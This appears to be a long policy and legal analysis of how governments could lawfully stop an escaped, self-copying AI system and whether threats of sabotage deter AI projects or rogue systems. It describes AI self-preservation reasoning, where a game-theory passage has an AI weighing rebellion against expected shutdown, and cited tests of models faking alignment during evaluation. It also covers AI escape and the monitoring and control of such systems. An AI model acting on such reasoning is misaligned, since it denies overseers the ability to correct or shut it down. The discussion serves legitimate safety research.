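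The same law could let the secretary send the order to whoever controls the machines, including colocation operators and internet carriers, and could protect them from lawsuits if they obey in good faith. Without that protection, an operator who gets an urgent call about a customer's server has good reason to consult a lawyer before acting.

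## What international law allows across borders

An American judge can authorize the FBI to clean up servers in Virginia but not in Frankfurt. To stop a rogue system abroad, officials need either the consent of the government there or a justification under international law for acting without it. No court could rule on that justification in time, so the government that acted would have to decide for itself whether it was valid, and other governments would decide afterwards whether to accept it.

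### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids countries to use force against each other's territory or independence. An opinion article in The National (2026) explains that the effects of an operation matter more than the means, so a cyberattack can count as force if it has the same effects as a bomb. The ban also covers threats, so if bombing a rival's data center would be illegal, threatening to bomb it is illegal too.

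An operation is lawful if the host government consents to it. Consent covers only what that government agreed to, so permission to copy a server's disk doesn't extend to wiping it. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each of them to keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. But the convention covers investigating crimes and sharing evidence, and doesn't oblige anyone to shut a machine down.

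The UN Security Council can authorize force against a threat to international peace. *Internet Attacks* pointed out in 2001 that this is a lower threshold than self-defense requires. The Council also does not have to find a state responsible. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, and it could presumably do the same for a rogue AI. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

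A country may also use force to defend itself against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify a forcible response. The response must be necessary and proportionate. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) treats armed force as necessary only if the victim has no reasonable alternative. Bombing a server would not be necessary, for example, if the local police could unplug it.

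The sabotage that MAIM predicts is hard to justify as self-defense, because an unfinished AI project hasn't attacked anyone. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor as a partial precedent, but the Security Council unanimously condemned that strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

### Self-defense against a system with no state behind it

A rogue system may do as much harm as an army, even if no government sent it. The UN Charter does not specify whether an armed attack must come from a state. In 2004 the International Court of Justice appeared to read the term as meaning an attack by a state, but many governments have since claimed self-defense against terrorist groups. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* argues that a country may lawfully use force on another's territory against a group that has carried out an armed attack.

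The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took a similar view. A group of independent lawyers wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE. It binds no one, but government lawyers often consult it.

These arguments are about groups of people, who have leaders and intentions, but a rogue system might have neither in the legal sense. The Tallinn experts discussed a case in which one country spies on another's computers and unexpectedly causes serious damage. Most thought intention was irrelevant and only the scale and effects mattered. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, takes up the same question for AI. If only scale and effects matter, a government could argue that a system that had killed hundreds of people had carried out an armed attack. It would have a much weaker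 case against a system that had only stolen money or copied itself.

Even a successful argument about the system does not settle what the victim may do to the country where the servers are. Some governments rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim may use force on another country's territory if that country won't or can't stop the attacker. The United States, Canada, Turkey and Australia invoked it for their strikes on Islamic State in Syria. The American law professor Ashley Deeks and other supporters attach conditions roughly like these:

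- The attack was serious enough to justify self-defense.
- The victim first asked the host government for consent or help, unless asking would have been useless or would have warned the attacker.
- The host had a reasonable time to act, and failed to.
- The victim uses no more force than it needs to stop the attacker.

Syria objected, and Mexico and Brazil have questioned whether the doctrine is law. Critics fear that powerful countries will decide for themselves that weaker ones are "unable".

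A rogue system makes the third condition especially hard to apply. Governments have had months to deal with militias on their territory, but a system could copy itself to another country in minutes, so even a host government with honest officials and competent police might be too slow. The victim state would have to show that its own operation could succeed in the time available, and tracing the machines may already have taken days. The host government might also regard a strike on its territory as an armed attack and claim self-defense in turn.

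### When disabling a server counts as force

A state that disables a server over the network may not need to claim self-defense, because many such operations fall short of force. The Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. An operation that kills people or physically destroys property qualifies, unless the harm is trivial. The experts could not agree on a clear rule for operations that do neither, so they listed factors that governments would probably consider, such as how severe, immediate and direct the harm was and whether the military was involved.

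The best-known test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, notes that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, though no state has officially said so. The paper expects the vast majority of cyber operations, including disruptive ones, to fall below the use-of-force threshold. The covert lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, such as tampering with training data, would probably fall below it too.

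An operation below the level of force may still violate sovereignty, a country's right to control what happens on its territory. The British government holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber intrusions, while the French government holds that one does. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the trade-off behind such positions: a strict rule protects a country from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad.

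The Tallinn experts agreed that physical damage can violate sovereignty, and most of them would treat a machine that needs new parts as damaged. They disagreed about a machine that needs only its software reinstalled, and still more about one that merely slows down. Applied to a rogue system's servers, their views suggest something like this:

| What happens to the foreign server | Probable classification |
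|---|---|
| Its programs stop, and a restart brings them back | Not force; sovereignty disputed |
| It needs its low-level software reinstalled | Perhaps a breach of sovereignty; force only if the consequences are severe |
| It needs new parts | A breach of sovereignty; probably force if the damage is widespread |
| A bomb destroys it | Force |

Programs sent to hunt the rogue system could breach these rules without anyone choosing a target. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that a state may lawfully use autonomous cyber capabilities if their effects stay within its own territory, but that effects in other states can amount to unlawful force unless the state is acting in self-defense. Vermeer's self-copying "digital vermin" would be very hard to keep out of other countries, and a government that released them would need a legal justification for each country they entered.

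### The plea of necessity

Under international law, a state can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation when it acts to protect an essential interest, even if the state it harms did nothing wrong. Countermeasures, the more usual response to a hostile cyber operation, are available only against a state that broke the law first. *The Plea of Necessity* examines how far necessity could excuse responses to hostile cyber operations.

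The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001:

1. The state faces a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest.
2. Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest.
3. The act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states affected, or of the international community as a whole.
4. The state did not contribute to the situation.
5. The obligation itself does not rule out the excuse.

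The Commission also ruled out necessity as an excuse for breaking the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression. Most lawyers therefore think necessity can't justify a bombing. It might justify a remote command that stops a server, if that command breached only the host country's sovereignty. Sweden's government wrote in 2022 that states could rarely rely on necessity for cyber operations.

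The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a close parallel. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall and began to leak. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The government stressed the danger and said it had tried everything else. No country protested, and the Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. But a data center stands on another country's soil with people inside, while the ship was abandoned on the high seas.

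The fourth condition could be the hardest to meet. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental danger had excused it from building a dam on the Danube. The court found the danger too uncertain, and added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway because it had helped bring about the situation. If a rogue system escaped from an American laboratory after officials had ignored warnings, other countries could make the same argument against the United States. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, a state that had neglected to regulate its developers would find it harder to plead necessity.

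A state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation for the damage. Owners of property destroyed in war usually receive less. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration in which a British company received nothing for telegraph cables that the US Navy had cut during its war with Spain, partly because the company's concessions required it to carry Spanish government messages.

### Data centers in wartime

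The law of armed conflict governs how each side fights a war, whoever started it. Bombing a data center in another country can itself start a war in the legal sense. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 started one. The strikes were the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

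The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A data center becomes one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if damaging it would, in the circumstances, give the attacker a definite military advantage. Both conditions depend mainly on what the building is used for, now or in the future. Storing military intelligence or running AI for combat operations would count. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon doesn't show that a particular building is used for such work, and having trained a military model there before the war isn't enough to make the building a military objective.

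Just Security found no public evidence that the American military used the buildings Iran hit. American rules generally require military data to stay inside the United States or on its bases. Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. If doubt remains, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

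Redundancy weakens the military case for a strike. If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one data center does little to stop it from using the data. According to Just Security, such a strike can still give a definite advantage, but only a small one. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the advantage, so an attacker who stands to gain little may cause less civilian harm.

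Lawyers disagree about what to count as civilian harm when soldiers and civilians share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so the loss of a bank's servers inside it doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* likewise argues for assessing a data center's structure, servers and data separately. On either view, the attacker must consider patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its systems, but not customers who can't open a banking app.

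Such harm is often hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services a data center runs. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at a data center in Strasbourg that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

The rule of precaution requires an attacker to do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm. In the Red Cross's view, an attacker that could cut off the military's servers with a cyber operation must consider doing so before using a bomb. Some of these rules may not apply to network operations, because lawyers disagree about which operations count as "attacks", as Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* explains.

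Retaliation doesn't turn a civilian building into a military objective. The October 2026 strikes on Yandex followed Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. A senior official familiar with the strikes told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game, according to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, said that hosting bots or propaganda accounts wouldn't make a building a military objective either, as UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* says the same of economic damage to the enemy, and adds that an attacker must judge each building separately, even if one company owns them all.

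These rules fit a rogue system badly. A data center becomes a military objective by helping an enemy fight, and a rogue system serves no country's armed forces. Unless lawyers treated the system itself as a party to the conflict, a building that hosted it might remain civilian, however dangerous the system was. If they did, redundancy would again be a problem. Destroying one of ten buildings with running copies would remove a tenth of the system's capacity, which the remaining copies could replace. A coordinated operation against all ten would offer a much greater military advantage, but only if investigators had found them all.

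### Treaties that restrict a nuclear pulse

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More than 120 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel. China, France and North Korea have not, though France is bound by public promises it made in 1974 to stop testing in the atmosphere. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it has never come into force.

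American officials assured the Senate in 1963 that the Partial Test Ban Treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, so a HEMP attack on an enemy might fall outside the treaty. An explosion intended to stop a rogue system would be harder to describe as an act of war, since there would be no enemy state, and the treaty's broad wording would then seem to prohibit it. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice.

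The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all nine nuclear-armed states have joined, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space in any other way. It does not forbid a missile that passes through space without going into orbit. A state could therefore keep warheads for an electromagnetic pulse on the ground without breaking this treaty, but not in orbit, where they might be quicker to use.

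Even without these treaties, a pulse would harm countries that had no part in the emergency. The pulse from an explosion 400 kilometers above Frankfurt would reach everything within about 2,200 kilometers, including Moscow. In wartime, neutral territory is inviolable, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit to military objectives. Any country that lost its power grid could also argue that it had suffered an armed attack.

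Supporters of a last-resort pulse could point to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether using them would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. That leaves room to argue that a pulse could be lawful against an attacker, but it does little to justify the harm to neighboring states.

### One escaped system and five responses

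Suppose a system escapes from an American laboratory and starts running on 40 rented servers in Uruguay. It disrupts American hospitals, and patients die. Uruguay's government knew nothing about it, and the same building serves local banks and clinics. The United States has several options:

1. It asks Uruguay to shut the servers down. If Uruguay agrees, its police or the building's operator can cut the power, and no further question of international law arises.
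2. Uruguay wants to help but needs two days to get a court order. It isn't unwilling, and it is "unable" only if two days is too long. The United States would need strong evidence that waiting would cost many more lives or let the system escape.
3. The United States sends a remote command that stops the rogue programs and leaves the servers intact. This is probably not force. If Uruguay complained that its sovereignty had been violated, the United States could plead necessity, but it would have to explain why it couldn't wait and whether its own negligence had contributed to the escape. The likely cost is a diplomatic protest and perhaps compensation.
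4. It bombs the building. That is force, and the deaths in American hospitals might not justify it while a remote command or a court order could still work. The building also serves no enemy's military, so it is probably a civilian object.
5. It uses a nuclear pulse. This would appear to break the 1963 treaty, and it would also hit Argentina and Brazil.

A prior agreement could settle consent, which causes most of the trouble in the second and third responses. Each member could agree that if its contact point didn't answer an urgent request within, say, two hours, a named foreign agency could stop the identified servers by reversible means. The agency would have to report what it had done and pay for any damage. The *Torrey Canyon* case is a precedent. Two years after Britain bombed the wreck, governments agreed on a convention that lets coastal states act against ships on the high seas that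 threaten them with serious oil pollution.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further, since it also covers military strikes. A narrower agreement on reversible shutdowns would probably be easier to sign, because a government would be risking a few hours of lost computing rather than an airstrike. Under either agreement, members would still lack the consent of countries that hadn't joined, and a rogue system that could choose where it ran might well choose one of them.

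## Would the threat of disabling deter anyone?

A shutdown agreement binds only the governments that sign it. A government that does not sign might still hold back if it expected an attack on its data centers otherwise, and some researchers think that AI systems with goals of their own would also respond to incentives. In both cases, deterrence depends largely on whether holding back would keep the target safe.

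### When a threat deters

A threat deters when the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the gain from going ahead, and when holding back avoids the attack. Let

- *p* be the chance of an attack if the target goes ahead;
- *r* be the chance of an attack if it holds back;
- *L* be the loss from an attack, including any gain that the attack wipes out;
- *G* be the gain from going ahead if nobody attacks.

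Going ahead is worth *G − p × L* on average, and holding back is worth *−r × L*. The threat therefore deters if

*(p − r) × L > G*

If *r* is zero, this is simply *p × L > G*. If *r* equals *p*, no loss is large enough to deter anyone.

As an invented example, suppose a government expects to gain $600 billion from an AI project, and an attack would cost it $1,000 billion. Its rivals have a 90 percent chance of noticing the project, the same chance of daring to attack it, and the same chance of succeeding, so *p*, the chance of all three, is 72.9 percent.

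| The project | *p* | *r* | *L* ($ billion) | (*p* − *r*) × *L* | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site that rivals can watch | 72.9% | 0 | 1,000 | 729 | Yes |
| Hidden, so rivals notice it half the time | 40.5% | 0 | 1,000 | 405 | No |
| Spread out, so an attack destroys half of it | 72.9% | 0 | 500 | 365 | No |
| One site, but rivals often attack harmless projects | 72.9% | 20% | 1,000 | 529 | No |

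Rivals who couldn't find the hidden project could still deter it by threatening a loss of about $1.5 trillion, but they would have to target something else, such as the power grid. MIRI's essay on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) similarly argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so a strong enough threat would have to include wider attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

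*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to MAIM, objects that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. That makes *L* hardly larger than *G* in the formula. If an attack wiped out the $600 billion gain and wasted another $50 billion, *p* would have to exceed 92 percent for the threat to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should threaten only the riskiest methods. This would make deterrence much easier. If a slower method that nobody would attack were worth $500 billion, the risky one would be worth only $100 billion more, and a 16 percent chance of attack would be enough to deter its use.

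### Whether rivals can see enough

For the threat to deter anyone, rivals have to be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Many laboratories may share the work. Spying also raises tensions, because spies who can watch a project may also be able to steal from it.

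A government could sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new design. Each government would know that the other might attack by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. If it were faster, they say, inspections could support earlier limits.

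The first point is fair, but it shows only that MAIM didn't create the problem. False alarms raise *r*, which weakens the threat, and they also risk starting a war. Inspections would lower *r*, but MIRI's essay points out that governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage work that they can't identify without inspections. Barnett and Scher rate the arrangement's risk of war as high.

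### Red lines and repeated sabotage

Even a government with good intelligence would have to decide when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A state could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, fully automated AI research, has this weakness too, since companies automate research a little at a time.

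Hendrycks and Khoja defend inexact red lines by pointing out that laws use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. The argument probably holds for flagrant cases, but it is weaker for the last few steps before full automation, where a rival would most need to know whether to attack.

Sabotage may also have to continue indefinitely. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training elsewhere. If someone tampers with a model during training, its developer can restore an earlier saved version. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them.

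Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and each act of sabotage delays it by two months. If rivals succeed once every six months, the project makes four months' progress in every six and finishes in about 36 months. To stop it completely, they would have to succeed every two months.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state that hardened its project and ignored every warning would at least have revealed its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". In saying this, they concede that sabotage may not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that security at leading projects will improve, and warns that if those projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

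### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it makes attacking first the normal response to a threatening project. During the Cold War, neither side gained by attacking first because neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Rehman and colleagues predicted that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

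Hendrycks and Khoja find the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction unhelpful, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have often strained its assumptions. Their reply addresses the criticism that MAIM is a poor copy of mutual assured destruction, but not the criticism that it is unstable. A government that must strike before a rival's project succeeds has less time to check an alarm than one that can always retaliate.

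The state making the threat also has reason to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this.

An open ultimatum could backfire. If China gave the United States six months to close its leading AI laboratory or face airstrikes, American leaders would probably refuse, since giving in would invite more ultimatums. They might use that time to hide data centers and speed up the work. Hendrycks and Khoja propose escalating in small steps to avoid this. They also argue that doing without MAIM wouldn't remove the danger, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

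Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

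Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. That includes cases in which China attacks, so the chance that the threat alone would be enough is presumably lower. The numbers are personal judgments, but even giving every step 80 percent would yield only 51 percent.

### Earlier red lines, or tougher data centers

MIRI's essay proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals can monitor a chip factory more easily than an algorithm, and they would have years to respond. The earlier red line would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's later draft treaty takes the same approach.

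Two RAND proposals would instead make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. There would then be little reason to threaten anyone. But if he is wrong, these defenses would leave rivals unable to stop a dangerous project and make a rogue system harder to switch off.

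Governments might also hold back without any threat, simply because a runaway AI could destroy them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason for doubting this. In a simplified version of the argument, whoever deploys first gets a prize *V*, and the loser gets a smaller amount *S*. Deployment by either country has a chance *m* of a catastrophe that costs both of them *D*. If a country is sure that its rival will deploy anyway, it compares

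*V − m × D* with *S − m × D*

The catastrophe counts equally against racing and holding back, so the country races whenever *V* is larger than *S*, however large *D* is. In an earlier RAND model that Tan discusses, a large enough danger could make both sides cooperate, but they choose before the race begins. Once each expects the other to continue, holding back no longer avoids the danger.

One point in favor of MAIM is that a threat of sabotage doesn't cancel in this way, because the attack falls only on the country that goes ahead. Tan finds that a large enough penalty on whoever deploys unsafely would end the race, as would sharing enough of the winner's prize, though Tan doesn't propose sabotage. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race. If Tan is right, a deadly accident might not bring the American and Chinese presidents together, although Jeremie and Edouard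 Harris expect that it would.

### Data centers as targets in 2026

The war with Iran showed that governments will attack data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, while the United States and Israel struck data centers in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck again, destroying Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

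These strikes are weak evidence about MAIM, because they weren't meant to stop an AI project. The war had already begun when Iran's drones hit Amazon, whereas a government that sabotaged a rival in peacetime would risk starting one. Iran also hit an American company's buildings in smaller neighboring countries, which is much less dangerous than hitting a rival power's best laboratory on its own soil.

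Iran seems to have struck data centers mainly as punishment. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military power with economic harm, and *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, presents the strikes as retaliation. The strikes didn't make the United States stop. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that the war showed no sign of easing in mid-September. But losing a few cloud sites was minor compared with everything else at stake in the war, so this doesn't show that a larger threat would fail.

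It is also hard to learn how a state would retaliate for losing a data center, because the two sides were already attacking each other for other reasons. The same is true of Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October. Russia did not respond to them with nuclear weapons, but it had already attacked Ukrainian data centers and was fighting a full-scale war.

A threat to data centers may weaken after the first time someone carries it out, because their owners and governments can adapt. The Gulf governments' ideas for dispersing or burying data centers would lower both *p* and *L*.

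### Threatening a system that copies itself

Unlike a government, which would still have a country to protect after losing its data centers, a rogue system has no population or territory to lose. Its surviving copies could carry on with the same goal.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) conclude in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that deterrence might make no sense against a highly capable, uncontrolled AI. They think such an AI is unlikely to weigh threats as a human adversary would, and that even force may stop working once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

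The threat of disabling might still deter a system that has a goal, because it usually can't achieve that goal after a shutdown. People might then be able to influence it if cooperating were its best way to survive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines this with a simple game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals.

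| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers.

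Threatening to shut down an AI does little to deter it from rebelling if it already expects to be shut down. Even a well-behaved AI can expect this, because a company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. If the AI expects a 95 percent chance of shutdown if it cooperates and 98 percent if it rebels, rebelling adds only three percentage points to the risk, so even a small gain could make it worthwhile. If it thinks rebelling would cut the chance to 80 percent, the threat of shutdown gives it a reason to rebel.

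Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising a cooperative AI that it will survive would be enough to remove the conflict between people and AI. They argue that people couldn't credibly commit to keeping the promise as AI became more capable. The promise would also remove the conflict only for some payoffs, because one side's gains would roughly equal the other's losses.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might, for example, provide a cure for a disease in exchange for computing time to use on its own goals. Both sides gain from each trade, and either would lose all future trades by attacking the other.

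Suppose trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so an AI that expects humans to stay peaceful does better by staying peaceful too. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, it should stay peaceful only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same.

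The two groups disagree partly because they consider different systems. Salib and Goldstein limit their model to moderately powerful AIs, which can resist people but would run a real risk by doing so. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and have no reason to fear them. Generous and colleagues are worried about a system closer to that stronger kind.

Offering a deal only to systems that had already escaped would reward escape, so the offer would have to come earlier. But today an AI can't make a contract that a court would enforce.

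Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to expected consequences, but sometimes by deceiving their evaluators. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models hid unwanted goals when they thought they were being evaluated. In one test, a deliberately misaligned version of Claude reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed the evaluation. A threat of retraining or shutdown could likewise teach a system to conceal its behavior rather than change it.

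### Observations that would settle the disputes

Allies should run a blind test to help settle the dispute over whether rivals could detect automated AI research. The United States could run such research at one of ten similar data centers, and British analysts could try to find it using only satellite images, data on power use and chip purchases, and other outside information. If they found it within weeks and seldom wrongly flagged the other nine, rivals could probably enforce a red line. If they needed months or often picked the wrong site, MAIM would depend on inspections. The analysts should repeat the test with the research spread over several sites.

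A developer could measure the effect of sabotage by hiring a team to tamper with a training run and its cooling controls. The key comparison is between the time the project takes to recover and the time the team needs to prepare its next attack. If recovery takes two days and preparation takes three months, sabotage won't stop a determined state.

No exercise can show whether a nuclear-armed state would back down, but its behavior before a crisis would give some indication. If the United States and China put new data centers in remote, exposed places and discuss limits on automated research, both part of the MAIM proposal, they probably take the threat seriously and want to manage it. Burying the data centers and keeping quiet may mean that they take it just as seriously but intend to defeat it. The first peacetime sabotage of a major AI project would reveal more, especially if the victim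 discovered who was responsible.

Researchers can test AI systems directly, and Generous and colleagues recommend studying rogue AI on a machine with no outside connections. An experiment could give agents a task that they can finish faster by breaking a rule. One group would hear nothing about shutdown, another would expect shutdown only for breaking the rule, and a third would expect it whatever they did. If only the second group broke the rule less often, the threat would work only when agents could avoid shutdown by complying, as the formula predicts. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with agents that believed nobody was watching. If the difference between the groups disappeared, the threat would work only on agents that thought they were being observed, and would be little help against a system that had already escaped.
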